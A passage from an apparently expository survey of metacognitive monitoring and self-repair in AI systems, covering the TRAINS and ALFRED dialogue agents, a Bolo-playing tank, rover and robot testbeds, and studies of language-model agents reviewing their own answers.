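| Action | The move on the map and the message to the user | Should I do that now or after sending Bullet? |
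| Observed result | Evidence that the move succeeded and the user accepts it | Is it there now? |

The run that Traum and colleagues report uses Toronto and Montreal, but the steps are the same for Boston and New York:

1. The program finds two trains that fit "the Boston train". It has no reason to prefer either, so it takes the first on its list, Metroliner. It records that the user intends Metroliner to go to New York, and moves the train.
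2. The user says "No". The program applies this to the exchange that has just taken place and adds the opposite belief, that the user does not intend Metroliner to go to New York.
3. Active logic's contradiction rule detects the conflict and sets both beliefs aside. Another rule reinstates the newer one.
4. The user repeats the request. The program finds the same two trains, but it now believes that Metroliner is wrong, so it sends Bullet.
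5. If the user rejects Bullet as well and repeats the request again, no candidate is left. The program says "Please specify the train by name", and the name the user gives overrides the earlier rejections.

To make the repair, the program has to keep the literal interpretation separate from the specific request. The user's words mean the same thing both times, and only the program's choice of train has to change. If the program had stored only the command to move Metroliner, it would have had no phrase to reinterpret.

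The program does very little diagnosis. When the user rejects a train, it picks another without checking whether it misheard the city or planned a bad route. It also takes "the Boston train" to mean a train that is in Boston now, a shortcut that Traum and colleagues describe as temporary. In one of their examples, Northstar is in Boston, while Metroliner started there and has moved on to Albany. A user could reasonably call either one the Boston train, but the program would consider only Northstar.

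Some corrections have no sensible reinterpretation. A user might ask the program to send Metroliner, see it move the train, and say "No, send Metroliner". The trains on the screen have colours instead of names, so the user may think the wrong one has moved. Traum and colleagues recommend that the program discuss the confusion with the user instead of undoing the move and repeating it. But under the rule in step 5, a name overrides earlier rejections, so the version they built would presumably send Metroliner again.

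### What ALFRED expects

ALFRED, short for Active Logic for Reason Enhanced Dialog, sits between a user and another system. It has to find the main verb in what the user typed, match it to a command the other system accepts, look up what objects the command needs, and identify those objects. It then sends the finished command. Josyula, Fults and colleagues attach expectations to these steps in *Application of MCL in a dialog agent*.

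Some of ALFRED's expectations limit how long each step should take and how long the user should go without saying something. Others concern content. The search for a main verb should produce a verb, and the search for objects should produce the right number of objects of the right types. The rest concern feedback. ALFRED can't see the effects of its commands, so it has to confirm them with the user or the other system. For instance, after telling a pool controller to start heating, it could expect a later temperature reading to be higher.

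When an expectation fails, ALFRED tries the responses listed for that failure one after another. Each response has its own expectations, so ALFRED can also detect when a repair fails.

### An unknown word

Suppose the user types "Send the Metro to Boston". ALFRED has records of three trains, Northstar, Bullet and Metroliner, but the word "Metro" is new to it. It recognises "send" as a command that requires a train and a city. Boston is a city, but ALFRED finds no matching train, so an expectation about content fails.

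ALFRED can still infer that "Metro" is a train's name, because the user has put it where the command needs a train. It looks for a stored link between "Metro" and a train it knows, and when it finds none, it asks "Which train is Metro?" An earlier version, from 2003, asked "What does 'Metro' mean?" The later question is easier to answer because the user can see that ALFRED has worked out that Metro is a train and still needs to learn which one.

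ALFRED now expects the name of a known train within a reasonable time. In the simplest case, the user types "Metroliner". This isn't a complete sentence, and ALFRED couldn't interpret it without the question. Because it is waiting for an answer, it reads the reply as "Metro is Metroliner", stores the new name, and carries out the original command.

Josyula and colleagues also describe a less helpful user, who answers "Subway". The reply contains no verb, so the expectation of finding one fails. ALFRED again supplies "is" and records that Metro is another name for Subway. It returns to the original command but cannot identify a train called Subway either. The first repair is still active and has not succeeded, so ALFRED asks "Which train is Subway?" The user answers "Metroliner". ALFRED can then follow the links from Metro to Subway to Metroliner and send the right train to Boston.

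The next time the user says "Metro", ALFRED can find the train without asking. In the same way, it can learn new phrasings for commands it already knows. In 2003, Josyula and colleagues were still working on how it could learn about objects or ideas entirely new to it.

ALFRED's method for understanding short answers could also cause it to learn something false. ALFRED accepted "Subway" as a name although no known train had that name. If a puzzled user had replied "Sorry?", ALFRED might have recorded that as another name for Metro. The published examples do not include a user who wants to withdraw a wrong answer.

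A related limitation is that ALFRED's store of concepts did not separate a word from the thing it names. The train Metroliner is silver, while the word "Metroliner" begins with M. Josyula and colleagues say that without this distinction, ALFRED could not properly process a remark about the word's spelling, or a request to ignore the previous command because it was a mistake.

### When the user does not answer

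If the user says nothing for too long, ALFRED may say "Please tell me what to do" or "Are you there?" If a question goes unanswered, ALFRED first repeats it and eventually stops expecting a reply. Each attempt has a time limit, which lets ALFRED detect when repetition is not helping.

The time limit is hard to set because a silent user may have left, may be waiting for the program to speak, or may still be preparing an answer. Someone who needs two seconds to type "yes" may need a minute to look up a train's name, so one limit for all questions would either interrupt people or leave the program waiting long after they had gone. Josyula and colleagues allow ALFRED to adjust the limit or learn a better one. *Metacognitive Guidance in a Dialog Agent* (McNany, Josyula and colleagues, 2013) reports on using a loop inside the agent to handle pauses.

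### The evidence from these systems

These exchanges show that the programs could make certain repairs, but not how often the repairs worked. Traum and colleagues say they had not yet carried out detailed user evaluations. Their evidence came from informal tests, including the run with the Toronto train, which they present as an illustration. We can learn little from that run about ordinary users, whose corrections may be vaguer or refer to something said several turns earlier.

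Later work on ALFRED covers more systems but has the same weakness. *Domain-Independent Reason-Enhanced Controller for Task-ORiented systems* (Josyula, Anderson and Perlis, 2004) reports tests with six systems, but gives no success rates: a simulated pool, a film player, toy trains, a simulated house, a home-design program and a chess program. Josyula's doctoral thesis the following year, *A Unified Theory Of Acting And Agency For A Universal Interfacing Agent*, describes the results of implementing ALFRED as "rudimentary". Measuring how far meta-dialogue improves a system's overall performance would settle the matter, and Perlis and Anderson had set out to learn this in *Metareasoning for More Effective Human-Computer Dialogue* (2002).

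The six tests suggest that ALFRED was fairly portable, since the developers could connect it to a new system just by changing its initial knowledge. But in every test the monitor had the same host, ALFRED. Josyula and colleagues describe this monitor as specific to its task and part of ALFRED's own code, and they planned a general one. In 2013, McNany and colleagues still described experiments with the general monitor as future work. The dialogue examples therefore support the idea of noticing and repairing misunderstandings more than the claim that one monitor can serve many hosts.

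### When to ask and when to guess

A program that asks about every doubtful word soon becomes tiresome. Traum and colleagues observe that users have little patience for repeated confirmations when things are going well. They suggest that whether to ask or guess should depend on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how hard the mistake would be to correct.

This can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the program's best guess is right, M the cost of a wrong guess, and Q the cost of asking. If a wrong guess reveals the right answer, guessing is better when

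(1 − p) × M < Q

Suppose answering a question takes the user 5 seconds and rejecting the wrong train takes 4. If two trains are equally likely, a guess takes 0.5 × 4 = 2 seconds of the user's time on average, so the program should guess. If the program controlled real trains and a wrong one took an hour to bring back, it should ask.

Whether to guess or ask also depends on the number of candidates. The TRAINS-96 version keeps guessing until it runs out of trains. With n equally likely trains, it will make (n − 1)/2 wrong guesses on average, which is 0.5 for two trains and 4.5 for ten. Rejecting 4.5 guesses would take the user 18 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for a question. Given these times, the program should guess when there are two or three candidates and ask when there are four or more. It doesn't make this calculation, and takes the first train on its list.

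ALFRED can also get help from sources other than the user. When it can't tell what "the Chicago train" refers to, it first searches its own knowledge. If it knows that the phrase means the train now at Chicago, it can ask the train system which one that is. It asks the user only if both attempts fail, which spares the user questions that a machine could have answered.

When the program does ask, it has to use terms the user will understand. Traum and colleagues discuss a system with separate components for city guides and air travel, one of which classified Boston as a town and the other as a city. Asking whether the user meant Boston the city or Boston the town would baffle anyone unfamiliar with the system's design. The program would do better to ask whether the user wanted a restaurant or a flight.

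Language models face the same choice, but they have no built-in equivalent of ALFRED's failed search for a train. A model can produce a plausible interpretation of almost any request, so it may choose one with no sign that the request was ambiguous. A designer could add a check by requiring the model to match each object in a command to the user's words or a stored record, and to ask the user when it finds no match or several.

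A test of such a model has to count unnecessary questions as well as necessary questions the model fails to ask. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests are ambiguous. A model that always asks will catch all 20 but interrupt the user needlessly 80 times, while a model that never asks will guess on all 20. If the test contained only the ambiguous requests, the model that always asks would get a perfect score.

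## Changing plan in games, rovers and robots

A tank in a video game or a rover on Mars often can't get help when its plan fails, so it has to find a better plan itself. The Maryland group tried the metacognitive loop on a game player, a simulated Mars rover and several mobile robots. Their accounts describe the designs in much more detail than the results.

### The tank and the pillbox

Bolo is a multiplayer game in which people or programs command tanks on a map of roads, swamps, walls, refuelling bases and gun emplacements called pillboxes. A neutral pillbox fires on every tank, while a friendly one fires only on other players' tanks. A dead pillbox is harmless, and a tank that captures it can make it friendly and use it for attack or defence. Haidarian and colleagues observe that many Bolo-playing programs play poorly and that unexpected complications easily fool them.

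The group's own player used a hierarchical task network planner, which breaks a large task into smaller ones until it reaches actions the tank can carry out directly, such as moving or firing. Schmill and colleagues say they deliberately chose a simplistic planner. They added a monitor that could call on methods for changing the planner's plans, rather than perfecting the planner itself.

The run they describe went as follows:

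1. The player could capture dead pillboxes, but it had no plan for a pillbox that fired back.
2. It approached a hostile pillbox, which destroyed the tank. This violated the monitor's main expectation, that the tank would survive.
3. The monitor compared the conditions in which the player had captured pillboxes with those in which it had failed. Only pillboxes with intact armour had destroyed the tank.
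4. The monitor looked for an action that would reduce a pillbox's armour. It would have tried a known one immediately, but it found none.
5. It ranked all the player's actions by how likely they were to have this effect, using a rule of thumb, and tested them until one worked. That action was firing at the pillbox.

The monitor relied on two established planning techniques. Means-ends analysis looks for an action that removes a difference between the current situation and the goal. Operator refinement corrects the planner's descriptions of its actions, known as operators, which list what each action requires and what it changes. In simplified form, the run corrected two descriptions:

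| Action | Description before | Description after |
|---|---|---|
| Capture a pillbox | Requires the tank to reach the pillbox | Also requires the pillbox to have no armour left |
| Fire at a pillbox | No known effect on armour | Reduces the pillbox's armour |

With both corrections, an ordinary planner given the goal of capturing the pillbox can schedule firing before capture, because the armour has to be removed first.

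The designers had already given the player the ability to fire and to read a pillbox's armour, the expectation of survival, the method for comparing cases and the rule for ranking actions. The player discovered by trial that firing reduces armour, but it could do so only because armour was among the things it recorded. Otherwise, the comparison in step 3 could not have found the cause.

Comparing successes with failures can also mislead when there are few cases. Suppose the player records ten irrelevant yes-or-no features of each encounter, each equally likely to be yes or no. After one failure and three successes, each feature has a 1 in 8 chance of separating the failure from all the successes by coincidence. On average, 1.25 of the ten will do so, and the monitor may act on one of them. After six successes, the average falls to about 0.16. A player with little experience therefore needs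 to use its experiments to check the comparison as well as to find a remedy.

Experiments carry little risk in Bolo because a destroyed tank returns to the game. Haidarian and colleagues point out that even a failed action taught the player something about what its actions do. They call the work a pilot study with preliminary results, and they report neither a win rate nor a comparison with the same planner without a monitor. The run shows that the method can find a new plan, but not how often it would.

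### A rover for testing faults

The grid learner could fail in only a few ways, too few to justify a general monitor, so the group designed a larger testbed. Schmill and colleagues describe simulated vehicles, such as Mars rovers or unmanned aircraft, controlled by three interacting components. A controller plans routes between points on a map, manages limited resources and can learn the effects of its actions. A language interface turns a user's typed requests into goals. A security broker decides where each vehicle may work and who may see its data. It might let a user see a rover's panoramic images but not its scientific measurements.

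In a system with several components, a failure can appear far from its source. If a user asks for a picture and receives nothing, the interface may have misunderstood a word, two security policies may conflict, or the rover may have made a useless observation because the terrain had changed. Schmill and colleagues planned to attach expectations to each point where one component asserted control over another, so that the monitor could find where a failure began.

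By 2008 the simulated rover and its controller worked, but ALFRED was still being revised to connect it to the monitor. The rover had seven actions and a mix of eight sensors and state variables, some continuous and some discrete. It carried out scripts containing scientific goals, and the controller produced simple expectations from its descriptions of the actions.

The group could block a route between two points or make one of the rover's sensors behave improperly. This is useful for testing diagnosis because the two faults can produce the same symptom. A blocked rover and a rover with a broken position sensor may each fail to report reaching its destination. Experimenters might never learn which fault a real rover had, but here they know which one they introduced, so they can count how often the monitor identifies it correctly.

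The testbed was more complete by the end of the project in 2012. Perlis and Cox describe rovers with separate planners for navigation and for the wider mission, both working with the general-purpose monitor. Other programs sent the rovers goals, introduced perturbations and scored their progress. *The Metacognitive Loop and Reasoning about Anomalies* (Schmill, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the monitor's design.

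This arrangement could have supported a controlled comparison between a rover with the monitor and one without it, using the same goals and faults. Perlis and Cox write that the loop improved performance in every type of system they had tried, including a robot navigation system. Their report does not give the rover's scores, so readers cannot judge from it how large the improvement was.

### Collisions as anomalies

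The group worked with robots before the rover. In 2003, Hennacy and colleagues worked on robot navigation using neural networks, which learn by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Anderson and Perlis included this work in their 2005 list of systems in which the loop had improved performance or sped up learning.

Maynord (2012) summarises a system in which a neural network learned to steer through an environment with obstacles. A monitor detected collisions and retrained the network, either from different initial weights or on selected inputs only. The network became proficient faster than it did without the monitor.

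Retraining from a new starting point can help when training has settled on a mediocre set of weights that small adjustments don't improve. Retraining on selected inputs makes more sense when the robot steers well in general but keeps hitting one kind of obstacle, because the network can then train on the cases it gets wrong. This can also cause catastrophic forgetting.

Maynord gives no figures for the improvement. The comparison also depends on how much training each network received. A network trained on its own collisions might learn faster because its training includes more difficult cases, and a fixed schedule with extra difficult cases might do as well. To show that the monitoring mattered, an experiment would have to train both networks for the same amount and vary only how the training cases were chosen.

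Perlis and Cox describe a later group of simulated search-and-rescue robots that avoid obstacles, find items of interest and collect them. When the number of collisions rises, it violates an expectation, and the monitor adjusts how far the robot stays from obstacles, how fast it moves and how long it spends planning its path. A person stepping onto ice for the first time similarly slows down and pays closer attention before learning how to walk on it.

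More caution can help even without a diagnosis. If a robot is hitting things, a wider margin should reduce collisions whether the building is more cluttered than usual or the robot's distance sensor has become slightly inaccurate. But too wide a margin can stop the robot from reaching parts of the building. A robot 40 centimetres wide that keeps 10 centimetres clear on each side needs a gap of 60 centimetres. If it increases the margin to 25 centimetres, it needs 90 and can no longer use an 80-centimetre doorway. It would have fewer collisions but also find fewer people, and a monitor that tracked only collisions would record the first change and miss the second.

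The group also configured the same monitoring software to connect to physical mobile robots at the Naval Research Laboratory, Franklin & Marshall College and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. It built controllers for two Corobot robots and set up test courses for them. This work is better evidence that the monitor was portable than the walk-throughs on paper, since the software had to exchange information with real machines. Perlis and Cox give no results from the courses, so there is evidence that the monitor connected to the robots but not that it improved their performance.

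### What is harder in a body

A simulated tank's exact position is available to its control program, but a robot has to estimate its position from sensor readings that contain errors. Cox and colleagues acknowledged that the loop's model of perception was weak, which matters more for robots than in a dialogue or on a grid. Even checking the expectation that a robot's position should change when its wheels turn takes some care.

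Suppose a rover drives at 4 centimetres a second and each position reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the errors are independent, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres. After one second, the rover should have moved 4 centimetres, which is too little to distinguish from error. After 14 seconds, it should have moved 56 centimetres. If a monitor then reports an anomaly whenever the measured distance is below 28 centimetres, it will raise a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time and miss a stuck rover equally often. A better sensor or more readings would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

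Physical effects also take time. A motor may need half an hour to warm up before the rover can drive, and a failing battery may seem healthy until an unusually cold night. If the monitor checks too soon, it will reject actions that are working. Schmill and colleagues partly solve this by allowing expectations about how fast a reading should change. If the motor should warm by two degrees a minute, the monitor can compare the temperature with that rate after five minutes.

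A repair may also cause damage. In 2005, NASA's Opportunity rover sank into a soft dune on Mars, where its wheels turned without moving it forward. Engineers practised with a test rover in sand on Earth before trying to drive Opportunity out, and took more than a month to free it. The loop would have detected the same mismatch between wheel movement and progress in the vehicle at the fence. But the small random movements that might free a vehicle from a fence could have dug Opportunity in deeper.

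In Bolo, the monitor could test actions almost freely and learn from its mistakes. Before experimenting, a robot needs to identify which of its actions it can undo. Driving back along its own tracks is fairly safe, but pushing harder against an unknown obstacle may permanently break a wheel.

### Stopping or trying again

Haidarian and colleagues say that a stuck robot should at least stop wasting effort and, ideally, have ways to get past the problem. Whether it should try them before calling for help depends on the likely damage. Let W be the time the robot would lose waiting for help and D the time it would lose if an attempt damaged it. If p is the probability that the attempt works and q the probability that it causes damage, and the attempt itself takes little time, trying first is better when

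p × W > q × D

Suppose an attempt works half the time. If a warehouse robot would wait 10 minutes for help and damage would put it out of action for 1,000 minutes, it should try as long as the risk of damage is below 1 in 200. If a rover would lose one day by waiting for advice from Earth but could lose the remaining 1,000 days of its mission by trying, the risk has to be below 1 in 2,000. The same repair can therefore be worth trying on one host but too risky on another, which is a reason for each host's designer to set the costs of its repairs.

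The robot will rarely have accurate estimates of p and q, especially in an unfamiliar situation. When q is uncertain and D is very large, stopping is usually the better choice, though it is not always safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, a car that halts in fast traffic may cause a crash, and a rover that waits too long may run short of power. The designer has to provide a safe state for each situation, such as landing, pulling over or switching off instruments, because a general instruction to shut down doesn't specify how to do so safely.

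### Replanning on Mars

Rovers now make some of these adjustments themselves. In a talk on operating NASA's Perseverance rover, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2025) describes Simple Planner, a system with parts on the rover and on the ground. It lets Perseverance adjust to unexpected conditions, such as changes in Martian temperature or battery performance. The rover can also respond when an activity fails or finishes early or late.

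Each of these is a mismatch between a plan and what happened, so the approach resembles the metacognitive loop. But changing a schedule often requires no diagnosis. If an observation runs ten minutes late, the activities that depend on it have to move, whatever caused the delay. Rescheduling is therefore simpler than the monitor's search through possible failures, though it won't help much if the same instrument runs late every day because it is wearing out.

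Simple Planner also responds when things go better than expected. An activity that finishes early can leave time or energy for something else. A rover with an expected finishing time for each activity can detect early finishes as well as delays. Like the learners on the grid, however, it can detect them only in the activities it carries out.

Perseverance shows that engineers responsible for a very expensive robot consider some self-adjustment worth having. It is not evidence that a general-purpose monitor works, because Simple Planner is specific to one mission and adjusts that mission's activities.

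### Detecting failures in a learned policy

Expectations are harder to write for a robot whose controller is a neural network trained on demonstrations. A planner's description of "pick up the cup" includes the expectation that the cup will end up in the gripper, but a learned policy may turn camera images directly into motor commands, with no description of what each movement should achieve.

One solution is to train a second program to score how unusual each moment of a run is. The score might rise when the camera images differ from those in training, or when the policy's proposed movements are inconsistent. The designer records the scores during successful runs and sets the alarm threshold high enough that few of these runs would exceed it. This requires no examples of failure, which are expensive to collect when a failure may break the robot.

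The designer has to set the false-alarm rate for a whole run, since even a rare error becomes likely over many checks. If each check has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a run with 200 checks has an 87 per cent chance of at least one. Keeping that chance to 5 per cent requires a rate of about 1 in 3,900 for each check. Neighbouring camera images are so similar that checks on them may not be independent, so measuring the rate on complete runs is safer.

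A detection rate is also of little use unless the alarm comes early enough to act on. A robot that notices a glass slipping can tighten its grip or lower its arm, but once the glass has fallen it can only stop and ask someone to clean up. A fair test would report how many failures the detector caught in time, how many successful runs it interrupted, and whether the robot's response saved the task. The last measure matters because a robot can detect a failure perfectly and still have no useful alternative, unless its designer has provided a safe fallback, as Nguyen and Huynh's method requires.

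### Deciding when to ask a person

A robot can sometimes avoid a failure by asking a person for help before it acts. In 2023, Ren and colleagues developed a statistical rule for robots that use a language model to choose their next action. The model proposes several actions and gives a confidence value for each. The robot discards those with low confidence. If exactly one action is left, the robot performs it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

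The rule uses conformal prediction to set the minimum confidence an action needs for the robot to keep it. The designers collect situations in which they know the right action, and record 1 minus the model's confidence in that action. With 19 such situations and an accepted error rate of 10 per cent, they put the values in ascending order and take the 18th, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If this value is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.2.

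Suppose someone asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a confidence of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both remain, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.85 and no other action reaches 0.2, the robot goes ahead without asking.

The method guarantees that, on average, the actions the robot keeps will include the right one at least 90 per cent of the time. This does not require the model's confidence values to be accurate probabilities, but if they are poor, the robot keeps more actions and asks more often.

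The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as those the designers used to set the threshold. A perturbation can break this assumption. In a kitchen with unfamiliar equipment, the model may be confidently wrong, and the robot will then act without asking. The robot would still need to check the results of its actions against expectations, such as that the bowl will be in the microwave when it closes the door.

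## Language-model agents that check their own work

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or running a command, and receives the result of each one before choosing the next. Such an agent can be the host of a metacognitive loop. The monitor is often the same model with a second set of instructions, such as "check your answer and fix any mistakes". This saves the designer from building a separate monitor, but the monitor then has the same gaps in knowledge as the host.

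Suppose an agent has to fix an online shop that charges some customers twice:

| Stage | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Note | Makes a test purchase, expects one charge and finds two |
| Assess | Reads the server's log and finds that the payment page resends slow orders |
| Guide | Changes the page so that it sends each order once, then repeats the test purchase |

If the second purchase also produces two charges, the agent can look for another cause, try a different approach, ask the user or stop.

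A language-model agent can write its own expectations for each task and diagnose a fault in specific terms, which the Maryland group's general ontologies could not do. But it may skip a check, such as a test purchase, unless the designer requires it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts traditional programs, which raise an error at the point where they fail, with agents, which can fail silently and carry on to a wrong result.

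### Noticing, locating and correcting

To repair a mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the cause and correct it. A model can be good at one of these steps and poor at another, as the title of *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) suggests.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared revision with and without guidance on 1,000 problems in law, mathematics and other subjects. Each problem had a checklist of about ten points, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 29.5 per cent of the problems at its first attempt and 31.3 per cent after four chances to revise without help. When the researchers gave it the checklists, it reached 75.8 per cent. The model could evidently supply much of what was missing once told what to look for. The comparison probably exaggerates this ability, because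 the researchers generated most of the checklists from reference answers, and a checklist item may give away part of the answer.

Finding the cause of a failure is especially hard in long tasks. An agent might misread a file at step 7 and get its first error message at step 60, after dozens of steps that were reasonable given the misreading. *FALAT* (2026) defines the decisive error as one that, if corrected, would make the task succeed.

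*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 could identify the faulty step in failed runs. When simply prompted to judge the run, they were right only 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Turning each run into a graph of its steps and checking parts of the graph against rules raised accuracy, but only to between 28 and 31 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the gain from structure supports the Maryland group's plan to attach expectations to each point where one component of its rover controlled another.

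### Reviewing an answer without new evidence

Some early studies reported that language models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that several of these gains depended on outside help. The earlier researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could not change an answer that was already right.

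GPT-4 initially scored 95.5 per cent on a sample of school mathematics problems. With outside help in deciding which answers to change, its score rose to 97.5 per cent. When it had to decide for itself, its score fell to 91.5 per cent after one review and 89.0 after two.

Huang and colleagues also pointed out that reviewing an answer takes extra computation that could be used in other ways. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers for two rounds, they produced nine responses per problem and scored 83.0 per cent, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2 per cent. The models are now old, but a study that compares a reviewed answer only with a single unreviewed one still fails to account for the extra computation.

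A review can lower the score even when the model is much better at fixing wrong answers than it is prone to spoiling right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Here A is the accuracy before the review, R is the proportion of wrong answers the review corrects, and H is the proportion of right answers it makes wrong.

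One of Zhang's examples is Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length. It first answered 1,220 of 1,319 mathematics problems correctly. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 27 of the 99 wrong ones (27 per cent) but changed 31 of the right ones to wrong ones (2.5 per cent). Its score fell by four problems because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones. About half of the first attempts reached a length limit before the model had finished reasoning, so its results might differ without the limit.

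By this formula, a review helps only if R/H is greater than A/(1 − A). R just has to exceed H if half the first answers are right, but it has to be more than 19 times H if 95 per cent are right.

Zhang tested 29 downloadable models, although not every model took every test. Reviewing their own answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The largest gain in mathematics was for Llama-3.1-8B, which corrected 381 answers and spoiled 44, raising its score from 17 to 43 per cent. That starting score is very low for school mathematics, so the first attempt may not have measured the model's ability well. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier gains came from giving a model better instructions for the review than for the original task.

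### Shared errors

A model can learn something new about its answer from outside evidence, such as a failed test or a user's objection. If it only rereads the answer, it relies on the same training and materials as before. It may catch a slip in arithmetic, but if it misunderstood the task the first time, it will probably misunderstand it again.

Suppose an agent gives wrong answers 20 per cent of the time, and a reviewer approves 90 per cent of its right answers. If the reviewer approves only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance that an approved answer is wrong falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.72), or about 5 per cent. But if the reviewer shares most of the agent's errors and approves 90 per cent of the wrong answers, the chance stays at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.72), or 20 per cent, so approval gives the user no information about whether an answer is right.

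Using a different model as the reviewer may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges accepted wrong answers when they had made the same mistake. These judges also tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from the same company or family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as likely to share errors as judges from the same company. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

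A model sometimes has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning were, on average, 64.5 per cent less likely to answer correctly when the error was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89 per cent.

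This is encouraging, but the models might never have made the planted errors themselves. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of these. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model showed some ability to recover from planted errors, but these too might be errors the models would never have made.

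### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and often include remarks such as "let me check that". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much this checking contributed. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and marked every point where a model reached a possible answer.

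After the models first reached an answer, more than 90 per cent of their further reflections led back to the same answer. This later reasoning made up between 17 and 48 per cent of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would seem more useful.

The study counted everything before the first answer as part of the first attempt, including any mistakes the model corrected along the way. Its results therefore concern checks on a finished answer and don't show how much models correct themselves while working towards one.

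Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *SIRIS*. They tested 13 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on choosing the fastest of several designs for a computer system, using a simulator that the researchers had altered. The alteration changed the simulator's predictions in all 58 problems, but it changed which design came out best in only half of them. A model that always trusted the simulator would therefore get half the problems right.

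After choosing, each model reviewed its choice without any new evidence. Each model attempted every problem three times, making 174 choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 12 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same generation, corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong, a net gain of only 1 point.

The review clearly helped Sol but barely helped the other model. Part of Sol's gain may have come from the wording of the review request, which asked for any limitation of the simulator that mattered. The first request had not mentioned limitations, and a fairer baseline would have included this question. Hwang and colleagues also found that models could identify the simulator's fault and still choose the wrong design.

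The 2023 finding does not hold for all current models, since some improve their answers by reviewing them. But neither training in reasoning nor a recent release date guarantees an improvement. A designer who wants to rely on self-review has to measure how many errors it corrects and how many it introduces for the particular model and task.

### SAMI and its second level

SAMI is a social agent that introduces students to one another in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) proposes a second level to correct SAMI's mistakes. By then, SAMI had served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. The paper cites the Maryland group's monitor among earlier work of this kind.

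At the first level, ChatGPT reads a student's introduction on the course forum and extracts details such as hobbies and location. SAMI stores these in a knowledge base, finds students with something in common, and has ChatGPT write the recommendations. SAMI sometimes invents, misses or misinterprets a detail. For example, it may record a city where the student used to live as their current home. Students also ask for changes when they move.

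The second level starts work when a student asks for a correction. It has an explicit model of the first level, which describes SAMI's tasks, the methods that carry them out and the knowledge they use. For a message such as "I don't live in New York", it goes through these steps:

1. It compares the message with the descriptions of SAMI's tasks and picks the most similar one. If none is similar enough, it stops.
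2. It retrieves the student's original post and stored details, and ChatGPT classifies the error.
3. It looks up a revision function for that task in a library and uses it to update the student's record.
4. It sends the student an explanation of what it has changed.

In the metacognitive loop's terms, the student notes the anomaly, and the second level assesses it and guides a response. The procedure does not check whether the repair worked, so the student may have to notice a failed repair too. The repair changes the student's record but not the extraction method, so although SAMI recovers from the error, ChatGPT could make the same mistake with the next student's post.

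Kim and colleagues evaluated the second level on 20 cases built from real student data. They planted errors in 15 of the records, used the other five to test requested updates, and wrote short messages like the ones students send. The second level correctly identified the task and type of error in 15 cases and correctly revised the record in 18. In three cases, it made the right repair despite a wrong diagnosis, which fits the Maryland group's view that a system can often improve without knowing the exact cause. The researchers rated all 20 explanations correct and complete, even though two of the repairs had failed.

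With only 20 cases, 15 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. All four types of problem in the diagnosis test belonged to the same task, extracting details from posts, so the test could not show whether the second level would find the right task when the fault might lie in any of several. The researchers also did not compare their method with the simpler one of giving ChatGPT the post, the record and the student's message and asking for a corrected record.

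The second level was planned for introduction in a course of more than 500 students in spring 2026. AI ALOE's *Newsletter Spring 26* (2026), from a research institute for adult and online learning, lists SAMI among the tools in a 500-student course, but the experiment it describes is about collecting data on learners. The ten semesters of use are therefore evidence of which errors SAMI makes, and the published evidence that the second level can correct them is the 20 constructed cases.

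### Which checks to place outside the model

Designers should use an ordinary program to check anything it can check reliably, such as whether code runs, a file exists or a column of figures adds up to the stated total. Limits on spending and on access to other systems should also be enforced outside the model, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may misjudge whether to continue.

A test that an agent writes for its own code is only partly independent. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders "over £50", and the agent takes this to include orders of exactly £50. It will probably make the same mistake in the code and the test, so the test will pass. A person or a separate process should therefore write the most important tests, and the agent should not have permission to change them.

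A model can review qualities that are hard for a program to check, such as the clarity of an explanation. The results from Lee and colleagues suggest giving the model specific criteria rather than a general request to improve the answer. If the review isn't reliable enough for the agent to replace an answer automatically, the agent can show a person both the original and the revision.

### When to limit retries

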